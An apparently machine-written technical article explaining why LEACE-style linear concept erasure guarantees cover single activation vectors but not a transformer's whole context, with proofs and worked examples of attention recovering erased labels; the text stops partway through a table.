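# Linear concept erasure in transformers: why a guarantee for single activation vectors does not cover the whole context

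## Activation vectors, concepts and erasure

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the numbers inside a neural network so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. The proof that these methods work applies to one list of numbers at a time. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes with many such lists at once, one for each piece of its input.

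A transformer processing a biography that begins "She trained as a surgeon in Leeds, and her first post was in Cardiff" holds an activation vector, a list of numbers, for each word. An engineer fits an eraser for gender, applies it to every vector, and finds that a linear classifier trained on any one of the edited vectors does no better than guessing. The next layer, however, combines the vectors from the whole sentence and passes the result through nonlinear functions. Neither the engineer's check nor the proof behind the eraser covers that kind of computation.

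In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) measured a case of this in AION-1, a transformer trained on telescope data. The property they erased was spatial extent, roughly how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. They averaged the model's activation vectors for each galaxy into one and erased spatial extent at the output of the first of the model's twelve blocks. Before the edit, a linear regression on the average predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.903, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The edit reduced the R² to 0, but one attention step later it was 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

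### What a transformer does with its context

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words; in AION-1, they are nine brightness and dust measurements plus 576 image patches. Each token has a position in the input sequence, and at each layer the model computes one list of numbers per position, called an activation vector or hidden state. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used vectors with 512 entries, and AION-1's base version uses 768.

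Each layer computes an update and adds it to these vectors rather than replacing them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Information that one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. An eraser, applied from outside the model, deletes information from the total at one layer, but any later layer can add it back.

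Each layer makes two updates, and the first is attention. From the activation vector $h_i$ at position $i$, an attention head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values from many positions $j$:

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

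Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, so its value dominates the sum. Several heads run in parallel (eight in the original model), and another learned matrix maps their outputs back to full length before the layer adds them to the stream. In an encoder such as AION-1's or BERT (an older language model that many erasure experiments use), every position can use information from every other. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last one can use the whole preceding context.

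Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions it takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. If the weights were fixed, the head would be a linear function of the activation vectors. But the weights depend on those same vectors through a product and an exponential, so attention as a whole is not linear.

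The second update comes from the feed-forward layer, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (the original model set negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, using the same matrices. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer then transforms it at each position.

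In AION-1, the stream just after the second block's attention is the sum of the erased vectors and the attention update. The average of the erased vectors had no linear relation to spatial extent, so the relation that appeared in the later regression must have come from the attention update.

### Concepts, labels and probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Erasure requires a concrete label $Z$ for the concept, with a known value for each training example. A sequence label, such as the gender of a biography's subject or the extent of a galaxy, describes a whole input, so all positions share its value and any of them may hold evidence about it. A token label, such as part of speech, describes one position. Its value changes from word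 to word, although neighbouring words still offer clues (after "the", a noun or an adjective is likely).

A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict the label from activation vectors. Its score means little without a baseline, and the right baseline is the best constant guess. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, probed BERT for several linguistic properties. Always guessing the most common class was right 86.09% of the time for named-entity labels (person, place and so on) but only 31.76% of the time for coarse part of speech. A probe with 86% accuracy would therefore be no better than guessing for named-entity labels, but much better than guessing for coarse part of speech. For an erased concept, "chance" means the score of this constant guess, not 50%.

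The theory relies on three statistical ideas. The mean of a set of vectors is their average, entry by entry. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and is the average product of their deviations from their means. For a yes-or-no label, an entry of the vector has zero covariance with the label exactly when its mean is the same in both classes. Mutual information is broader because it measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, using any method of decoding.

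An entry of an activation vector can have zero covariance with a concept and still reveal it completely. Suppose one entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability in biographies of women and always 0 in biographies of men. Its mean is 0 for both, so its covariance with gender is zero. But its square is 1 for women and 0 for men, which identifies the gender every time. If the two classes are equally common, the mutual information between the entry and gender is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label.

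Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) base their case for erasure in *LEACE* on the idea that a model cannot use a concept if its hidden states have no mutual information with it. Since mutual information is hard to compute, they use a weaker condition, that no predictor in a chosen family beats a constant guess. This condition is called linear guardedness when the family is the linear predictors. They note that the condition keeps a model from using the concept only if the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors are much less expressive than a stack of attention and feed-forward layers.

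### Why people erase concepts

Linear concept erasure was first used for fairness. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted decisions on hiring or loans that do not depend on race, gender or age. They took a trained classifier, erased the protected attribute from the vector entering its final linear layer, and retrained only that layer on the edited vectors. The guarantee fits this use quite well because each input has a single vector and the layer that computes on it after erasure is linear.

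*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), however, proves that a multiclass linear classifier trained on guarded vectors can still leak a binary attribute through its outputs. It advises anyone who deploys linear erasure to consider how later steps will use the vectors.

Erasure is also a causal test of whether a model uses a piece of information, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from BERT's final vectors and measured how well the model still predicted words. Part of speech and phrase boundaries were both easy to probe, at 92.34% and about 85% accuracy. Erasing coarse part of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 89.65%. Erasing the starts of phrases had almost no effect on word prediction (94.00% before, 94.21% after).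 The test was much less informative for grammatical dependency labels, because the method had to delete 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones alone cut accuracy to 12.31%.

The benchmark *LIBERTy* (2026) defines the effect of a concept as the difference between a model's predictions before and after erasure. It applies this test only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent, and describes "erased" as ill-defined for a concept such as occupation.

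The third purpose is unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge or abilities. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026) studies systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, and includes two linear erasers among its baselines. *MPSelectTune* (2026) describes erasers as related to its own method, which instead retrains some of the model's parameters. Unlearning is the most demanding use of an eraser, because the information may have to be hidden from the rest of the network, or from an attacker who can train a new reader.

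### A short history of linear erasers

Early work on concept erasure targeted word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the differences between the vectors for pairs such as "he" and "she" to identify a gender subspace, then removed it from the vectors for gender-neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information remained.

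Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, the accuracy of linear gender classification fell from 100% to 49.3%. Adversarial projection, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains a linear predictor to minimise its error and a projection to maximise that error. Spectral removal, from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), computes the covariances between vector entries and labels and removes the directions that co-vary most. Removing two directions from word embeddings reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection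 removes a concept about as well as many rounds of INLP and changes the remaining space less.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), introduced in 2023, gives a formula for the smallest affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieves linear guardedness. To erase part of speech from BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than a constant guess. Later work has mostly targeted the information that linear methods leave behind. *MANCE* (2026), for example, runs a further eraser on vectors that LEACE has already edited and measures the remaining leakage.

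### Four units of a guarantee

All these methods take a table of vectors and labels and return an edit. In a table of word embeddings, each row is obviously one word. In a transformer, somebody has to decide what a row is. That choice fixes the unit of the guarantee, the object that the certificate describes. (The certificate is the proved statement that erased vectors have zero covariance with the label on the population used for fitting.)

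| Unit | What one row is | Where it occurs | Readers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen vector | The vector at one fixed place in each input | Belrose and colleagues: the summary token that BERT puts at the start of a biography | Any reader with access to other positions |
| A vector drawn from all positions | Any token's vector, pooled over many inputs | Elazar and colleagues: 100,000 random tokens | A reader that knows which position it has, or combines several |
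| An average over positions | One mean vector per input | Zhang and colleagues; *LIBERTy* | A reader that weights positions unequally, as attention does |
| The whole sequence | All of an input's vectors together | What an attention layer receives | Nonlinear readers, if the certificate is linear |

The choice of what counts as a row can affect which tokens are edited and how long each row is. When Elazar and colleagues fitted erasers on ordinary tokens in BERT's middle layers, they left out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input. They therefore did not edit those tokens, and the next attention layer could still read them in full. A row for a whole sequence can be very long. One galaxy in AION-1 has 585 positions of 768 numbers each, so its row would contain 449,280 numbers.

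Whatever the unit, the guarantee also applies only to a particular population. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) give the example of a dataset that is guarded for gender as a whole, although gender remains predictable among the nurses in it. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove language identity from model representations. A linear classifier's accuracy dropped clearly for the languages in the fitting data but stayed at almost 100% for others, including German, Turkish and Swahili.

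For a sequence label, if all inputs have the same length, the mean of the pooled vectors in a class equals the mean of the per-input averages in that class, so the pooled certificate holds exactly when the averaged one does. Neither certificate guarantees erasure at a particular position. For example, each input might have two positions and a label $z$ that is +1 or −1, with activation vector $z\,u$ at the first position and $-z\,u$ at the second, for some fixed vector $u$. The average is zero for every input, and the pooled vectors have mean zero in both classes. Since neither has any covariance with $z$, LEACE fitted on either would leave the vectors unchanged. An attention head that puts most of its weight on the first position then passes on $z$ almost unchanged.

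## What linear erasure proves about a single vector

The theorem behind LEACE is about one random vector $x$ with a label $Z$. Each row of the fitting table counts as one draw of $x$, whatever unit the row represents.

### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor turns the vector into one score per class, $\eta(x)=b+Mx$, where $M$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of constants. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the true class. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Examples include squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. The vector linearly guards the label if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor (one with $M=0$).

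Nobody could check this condition one loss at a time. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE*, prove that it is equivalent to conditions that are easy to check. Writing the label as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the following statements are all true or all false together:

- The vector linearly guards the label.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every entry of the vector has zero covariance with every entry of the label.
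- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The argument holds for any linear predictor $\eta$ and any convex loss $\mathcal L$.

1. Split the expected loss by class: $\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\eta(x),Z)]=\sum_z P(Z=z)\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\eta(x),z)\mid Z=z]$.
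2. By Jensen's inequality, the term for class $z$ is at least $\mathcal L(\mathbb E[\eta(x)\mid Z=z],\,z)$. In other words, replacing each prediction with its class average cannot raise the loss.
3. Because the predictor is linear, that class average is $b+M\,\mathbb E[x\mid Z=z]$.
4. Because the class means are equal, this is $b+M\,\mathbb E[x]$ for every class, which is a constant.

So no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. The proof needs convexity in step 2 and linearity in step 3. Step 3 fails for a predictor that squares its input, because the average of the squares depends on more than the average of $x$.

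For the converse, one loss is enough. Suppose a constant predictor is already optimal for cross-entropy. Its predicted probability for class $i$ must then be that class's frequency, $p_i$. A small change to the weights for class $i$ changes the expected loss at the rate

$$\mathbb E[(p_i-Z_i)\,x]=p_i\left(\mathbb E[x]-\mathbb E[x\mid Z=i]\right).$$

At an optimum this rate is zero, so the mean of class $i$ equals the overall mean. The negative of this rate is the covariance between $x$ and $Z_i$, so the two means are equal exactly when that covariance is zero.

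When a label is a quantity, such as the spatial extent of a galaxy, guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance only for squared error. Zhang and colleagues measured an R² of 0 right after erasing spatial extent from AION-1, which follows from this version of the theorem.

### The smallest edit that guards a label

An affine eraser has the form $r(x)=Ax+b$. The matrix $\Sigma_{xZ}$ contains the covariances between the vector's entries and the label's. Adding the constant $b$ does not change the covariance, so the covariance after the edit is $A\Sigma_{xZ}$, and the edited vector guards the label exactly when $A\Sigma_{xZ}=0$.

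Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. Belrose and colleagues point out that two earlier methods also satisfy it. One deletes the difference between two class means, and the other, spectral removal, satisfies the condition when it deletes every direction that co-varies with the label. Of the matrices that satisfy the condition, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb E\|r(x)-x\|^2$.

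The formula has three steps. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $x$, and suppose for simplicity that it has an inverse.

1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The entries of the result, $y=W(x-\mathbb E[x])$, are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Project: let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which $y$ co-varies with the label, the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{xZ}$. Then $Py$ holds all of the covariance with the label, and $y-Py$ holds none.
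3. Unwhiten: multiply $Py$ by $W^{+}$, which undoes the whitening, and subtract the result from the original vector.

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb E[x])$$

Whitening makes the minimum easy to find. With the mean subtracted, the original vector is $W^{+}y$, and the output of any competing linear edit is $Cy$ for some matrix $C$. Since the entries of $y$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $C$ and $W^{+}$. The guarding condition requires $C$ to be zero on the directions in $P$. $C$ is unconstrained on the other directions, so setting it equal to $W^{+}$ there minimizes the change and gives the formula. The argument works separately for each output coordinate, so the same eraser is optimal for any weighting of the coordinates.

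With $k$ classes, $P$ covers at most $k-1$ directions, because the label's entries always add up to 1. Erasing a yes-or-no label therefore removes one direction, and erasing the 18 part-of-speech tags in the BERT experiment removes 17.

Suppose $z$, $u$ and $v$ are three independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. Let $z$ be the label, and let the vector have entries $x_1=z+u$ and $x_2=u+v$. Both means are zero, and

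$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{xZ}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The three steps give

$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.789&-0.211\\-0.211&0.789\end{pmatrix},\quad P\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.933&-0.250\\-0.250&0.067\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{+}PW=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE therefore subtracts $x_1-x_2/2$ from the first entry and leaves the second alone:

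$$r(x_1,x_2)=\left(\tfrac{x_2}{2},\;x_2\right).$$

The new first entry has zero covariance with $z$ because $x_2$ has none. The change is $x_1-x_2/2=z+u/2-v/2$, whose mean square is $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=1.5$. An orthogonal projection would map the vector to $(0,x_2)$, a change with mean square $\mathbb E[x_1^2]=2$.

LEACE does better than the orthogonal projection because the guarding condition fixes only the direction that the eraser must delete, here the horizontal one, and not the line on which the results land. The orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on the vertical line $x_1=0$, so it removes $u$ from the first entry along with $z$. LEACE also moves points horizontally, but onto the slanted line $x_1=x_2/2$, because $x_2$ also contains $u$ and can be used to partly reconstruct what the first entry held. A projection that moves points at a slant to the line where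 they land is called oblique.

The two kinds of projection coincide when $P$ and $W$ commute, most simply when the covariance matrix is the identity. In activation steering, engineers change a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs, and they commonly remove a concept by projecting out the difference between the class means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this edit is LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. Otherwise it generally changes the vectors more than necessary, and if the mean is not zero, it generally shifts the average activation too.

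An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as in the example, where $(0,2)$ becomes $(1,2)$. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout a network, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the outputs became NaN (not a number). They solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. The mixture still guards the label because a weighted average of two matrices that cancel $\Sigma_{xZ}$ also cancels it.

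In the coin-flip example, the erased vector depends only on $u$ and $v$, so no reader of any kind can recover $z$ from it. This stronger result is specific to the example, since the theorem guarantees only the zero covariance.

### The four conditions of the certificate

The guarantee holds for a particular population of vectors, a particular label, linear predictors, and the sample used to fit the eraser. Any of these can be different when the eraser is applied.

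#### The population

As with gender among the nurses, a label guarded in a whole population can stay readable within a subgroup, and sometimes this is unavoidable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share one vector per X-ray instead of the image. In its dataset of 19,237 chest X-rays, the permitted task is to diagnose pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the label to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

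Covariance over the whole population is the sum of a part within the diagnosis groups and a part between them. After erasure the sum is zero:

$$0=\underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of images with a pneumothorax, and the subscript is 1 for those images and 0 for the rest. Within each group, $c$ is the covariance between the erased vector and the tube label, $\rho$ is the rate of tubes, and $\mu$ is the mean erased vector. If the vectors are still linearly useful for diagnosis, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ, so the second part is not zero. The first part then has to cancel it, so in at least one group the erased vectors still covary with the tube label.

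The trace was small but measurable. He and colleagues scored readers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They fitted LEACE on the same vectors the attacker had to classify, so the overall certificate held exactly for those vectors. A logistic regression that was given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. A variant of LEACE that erases the label within each diagnosis lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483, but it loses the certificate for the population as a whole.

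Belrose and colleagues note that editing activations at one layer of a network changes their distribution at every later layer. An eraser fitted on a later layer of the unedited model may therefore fail after earlier activations are edited, so they fit erasers one layer at a time when editing a whole network.

#### The label

The certificate covers only the label as coded in the table. In their experiments on large language models, Belrose and colleagues took part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger, so they erased the tagger's output, including its mistakes. Erasing coarse tags also does not guarantee that finer ones are erased. Nouns can have the same mean vector as verbs while singular and plural nouns have different means. Similarly, guarding two labels separately does not guard their combination. If two labels $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips coded +1 and −1, a vector entry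 equal to $ab$ has zero covariance with each label but reveals whether they agree.

One remedy is to erase a richer label, but that removes more directions. In the extreme case, *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second vector as the concept. In one construction, the covariance matrix between the two vectors is invertible, so only the zero matrix satisfies the guarding condition, and LEACE deletes everything. This happens even though the covariances are small, because the condition requires the covariance after erasure to be exactly zero.

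#### The readers

The theorem's guarantee against linear readers covers linear scores under convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose an entry of the vector is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise in one class, and always 0 in the other. Both means are 0, so the entry guards the label, and a logistic regression fitted to it would settle on a weight of zero. But if the classes are equally common, a rule that assigns everything below −0.5 to the first class is right 95% of the time. The classes have the same average score, but very different shares of them fall below the cut-off, which matters if the score decides who gets an interview. He et al. make the same point about AUROC, which depends on the ranking of scores and not on their means.

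The multiclass leak in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* has the same cause. The raw scores computed from a guarded vector cannot encode the label linearly, but the class with the highest score can, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. In the paper's example, the classifier outputs the quadrant of the plane that contains the vector, and the quadrant determines the guarded label. With enough classes, the classifier's choices can reveal the label almost completely.

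Small neural networks can recover even more information about an erased attribute. He and colleagues erased attributes from the vectors of four image models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 across the models, while attackers with two hidden layers averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

#### The fitted sample

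The CelebA linear attackers scored slightly above chance because erasers in practice use estimated means and covariances. On the sample used for fitting, the estimated covariance between the erased activations and the label is zero by construction, and linear probes trained and tested on that sample scored exactly 0.5 in every CelebA run. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, explain why such a score is only an algebraic check. When the class means are equal, a logistic regression that starts at zero weights has zero gradient, so training never changes the weights.

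To measure the error on new data, they used separate samples to fit the eraser, train the attacker and test it. In a simulation with 1,024 independent entries, the label was the sign of the first entry, so a perfect eraser would delete that entry alone. With it, the attacker scored 0.499. An eraser that deletes the estimated difference in means left much more:

| Examples used to fit the eraser | Linear attacker's AUROC on new data |
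|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |

LEACE gave similar results on real features. For images of hands that do or do not touch an object, the attacker's score fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. For video clips of the moment of touch, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. Jin and colleagues used a covariance estimate pulled towards a simpler matrix to make it more stable, but the leak remained.

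He and colleagues give a rough formula for the leak. The eraser removes the estimated direction of the mean difference, which misses the true direction by a small error in each of the $d$ entries. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the mean difference that remains is about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $n$ is the number of fitting examples and $p$ is the share with the attribute. The strength of the concept does not appear in it, provided the concept is strong compared with the error. From this they derive a rough upper limit on a linear attacker's AUROC. For vectors with 768 entries and a label split evenly, bringing that limit down to 0.55 takes about 97,000 examples. Belrose and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens to fit each eraser in their language-model experiments, so this error was probably small there, although tokens from the same document are not independent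 examples and count for less than their number suggests.

A probe that performs at chance is evidence of erasure only if it was trained and tested on data not used to fit the eraser. Even then, the result applies only to that kind of probe and to the population the data came from.

### What the LEACE authors expect of nonlinear readers

Belrose and colleagues chose linear erasure because it is simple and tractable. Interpretability research had found that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, which suggested to them that erasing a concept from a deep network might not need nonlinear methods. They still wanted tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with measures of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way.

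They are much more pessimistic about nonlinear erasure. Earlier erasers built for one family of nonlinear readers had not worked well against others. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no tractable method can nondestructively edit a vector to stop a general nonlinear adversary from extracting the concept. They reason that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that a vector could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form. An eraser would then have to find information that no feasible computation can decode.

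This is a conjecture about the worst case, stated without proof. The word "nondestructively" is essential because mapping every vector to the same constant defeats any adversary. Activations in trained networks are presumably not encrypted, so the conjecture does not rule out erasers that work well against the nonlinear readers found in practice. But it is a reason to doubt that nonlinear erasure will ever have a certificate as general and as easy to compute as LEACE's.

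### An eraser cannot add information about the label

One guarantee does extend to nonlinear readers, though it is weaker. The data processing inequality is a basic result of information theory: if a computation has access to $Z$ only through $x$, its output cannot contain more information about $Z$ than $x$ did. For an eraser $r$,

$$I(r(x);Z)\le I(x;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. LEACE needs labels during fitting, but once fitted it is a fixed function that takes only the vector. Applied to a new input, it therefore cannot add information about that input's label. Oracle LEACE, which uses the true label of each input it edits, falls outside this argument.

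The inequality sets no minimum on how much information an eraser removes. For example, LEACE would not change the earlier entry that was ±1 for women and 0 for men, so the full bit of information about gender would remain. It also doesn't limit how easily a reader can use what remains. A small network trained on a limited sample may do better on the edited vectors than on the originals, even though editing adds no information.

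In a transformer, the condition "only through $x$" holds for the feed-forward layer but not for attention. The feed-forward layer computes its update at a position from the vector at that position alone, so if that vector has been erased, the update can contain no more information about the label than the vector does. Attention also takes in vectors from other positions, so its update can contain more. The inequality still holds for the context as a whole, so nothing the model computes can contain more information about the label than all the erased vectors do together. But together they can contain much more than any one of them. He et al. give an example with two independent fair bits, $B$ and $Z$. A vector that records only whether the bits differ contains no information about $Z$, and neither does a vector that records only $B$. If the context holds these vectors at two different positions,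 a reader with both can work out $Z$ every time.

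## How attention recovers a concept from several positions

Part of the single-vector guarantee extends to a whole context. Suppose an input has $n$ positions with activation vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, and each position, checked separately across the population, has zero covariance with a sequence label $Z$. Multiply each vector by a fixed matrix $B_j$, add up the results, and add a constant $b$. Covariance is linear, so

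$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(b+\sum_j B_jh_j,\;Z\Big)=\sum_j B_j\operatorname{Cov}(h_j,Z)=0.$$

*LEACE* contains the one-vector case of this identity, and each extra position adds another term equal to zero. The matrices can be anything, as long as they are the same for every input. The result therefore covers the average over positions, the difference between two positions, and a linear probe on the concatenated vectors.

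It also covers an attention head with fixed attention weights, since Elhage and colleagues point out that such a head is a linear function of the activation vectors. Here $B_j=A_{ij}W_OW_V$, where $W_O$ is the output matrix, and the head's output at every position $i$ guards the label. Adding that output to the residual stream keeps the covariance at zero. A stack of such layers, without feed-forward layers between them, would keep the label guarded at every layer.

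So if a sequence label becomes linearly readable just after attention, either some position was not guarded for it, or the attention weights varied from input to input. An experimenter could tell these apart by replacing the weights with their averages over a dataset, using the same averages for every input. If the label is still linearly readable, some position was unguarded. Reusing the weights that the unedited model computed for each input would not be enough, because those vary with the input and may depend on the label.

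Most transformers normalise each vector before attention, which roughly means dividing it by its length. This is not a fixed linear operation, so it can make class means differ even if they were equal before. For example, suppose the vector is $(1,\pm\sqrt3)$ with a random sign in one class and always $(1,0)$ in the other. Both classes have mean $(1,0)$, but after division by length the means are $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$. In their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues applied the eraser after normalisation, so attention received the guarded vectors.

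Constructed examples small enough to check by hand show how the other conditions can fail.

### Pooled fitting

A guarantee for pooled vectors may fail at every individual position, as in the earlier example where two positions hold a label $z=\pm1$ with opposite signs. Suppose we add a second entry that marks the position, so position 1 holds $(z,1)$ and position 2 holds $(-z,-1)$. LEACE still leaves every vector unchanged.

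Now let an attention head give each position a score of 1.5 times its second entry. The scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the softmax weights are 0.9526 and 0.0474. The weighted sum of the first entries is

$$0.9526\,z-0.0474\,z\approx0.905\,z,$$

and a linear probe on this output is right every time. The weights are the same for both values of $z$, so the head is a fixed linear combination. The label gets through because position 1 was never guarded.

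Such exact cancellation may look like an unlikely coincidence, but pooled erasure can produce it. Suppose instead that position 1 holds $(z,0)$ and position 2 holds $(0,z)$, so that the concept lies along a different direction at each position. The pooled class means are now $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, and LEACE deletes the direction $(1,1)$. The edited vectors are

$$\left(\tfrac z2,-\tfrac z2\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(-\tfrac z2,\tfrac z2\right).$$

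The pool is now guarded, but each position still reveals $z$ completely, with opposite signs.

More generally, for a yes-or-no label and an invertible covariance matrix, LEACE maps only one direction to zero, the difference between the pooled class means. A position is guarded afterwards only if its own difference in class means lies along that direction or was already zero. The more a concept's direction varies across a context, the more of it a pooled eraser leaves at individual positions. Zhang and colleagues confirmed erasure in AION-1 on the average over 585 positions, a test that would not reveal these traces.

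### Copies of token labels

Guarding a sequence label everywhere takes one condition per position. For a token label, each vector is usually paired only with its own token's label. In the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, for example, Belrose and colleagues gave each word piece the tag of the word it belonged to. This guarantees that a token's label cannot be linearly recovered from its own vector, but it may still be recoverable from a neighbouring one.

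Suppose ten positions have labels $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, which are independent coin flips coded +1 and −1, and an earlier attention layer has copied each label one place to the right. Position $i$ then holds $(t_i,\,t_{i-1})$, where $t_0$ is another coin flip. Only the first entry covaries with $t_i$, so LEACE changes the vector to $(0,\,t_{i-1})$. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can now recover $t_i$ from position $i$ alone, but $t_i$ is still the second entry of the vector at position $i+1$, which is $(0,\,t_i)$.

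In an encoder, a head at position $i$ can use the next position. If it gives that position a score of 4 and the other nine a score of 0, the weight on the next position is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+9}\approx0.858.$$

The head's output is $0.858\,t_i$ plus 0.016 times each of the other nine copied labels. A linear regression on this output recovers $t_i$ with an R² of 0.997. In a model that generates text from left to right, position $i$ cannot use position $i+1$, but every later position can, including the last, where the model predicts the next token.

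Neighbouring words in real text have correlated labels, which helps erasure only partly. If the correlation is 0.5, LEACE also subtracts half of the token's own label from its copy of the previous token's label, leaving $t_i-\tfrac12t_{i+1}$ at position $i+1$. A linear regression on that entry still predicts $t_i$ with an R² of 0.75, and the entry's sign always equals $t_i$.

The attention weights are fixed here too. The result on linear combinations does not apply because it requires every vector in the context to have zero covariance with $t_i$, and the eraser was fitted to achieve this only for the vector at position $i$.

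### Joint encoding

Leakage is also possible when every position is guarded in the strongest sense. Let $z$ be the label and $s$ an independent random sign, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input have three positions:

$$h_1=(0,0),\qquad h_2=(s,1),\qquad h_3=(sz,0).$$

The vector $h_1$ is constant, $h_2$ does not involve $z$, and $h_3$ depends on $z$ only through $sz$, which is +1 half the time whatever $z$ is. Each vector is therefore independent of the label, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat a constant guess from any one of them. A linear probe on all six numbers also fails, because each number has zero covariance with the label. LEACE therefore leaves the vectors unchanged, whether the engineer fits it on each position separately or on all positions pooled.

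One head at position 3 computes its score for position $j$ as twice the product of the first entries of $h_3$ and $h_j$, and uses the second entry of $h_j$ as the value. The score for position 2 is $2\cdot sz\cdot s=2z$, where the random sign cancels because $s^2=1$. The score for position 1 is 0, and position 3's score for itself is $2(sz)^2=2$.

| Label | Scores for positions 1, 2, 3 | Weights after softmax | Output |
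|---|---|---|---|
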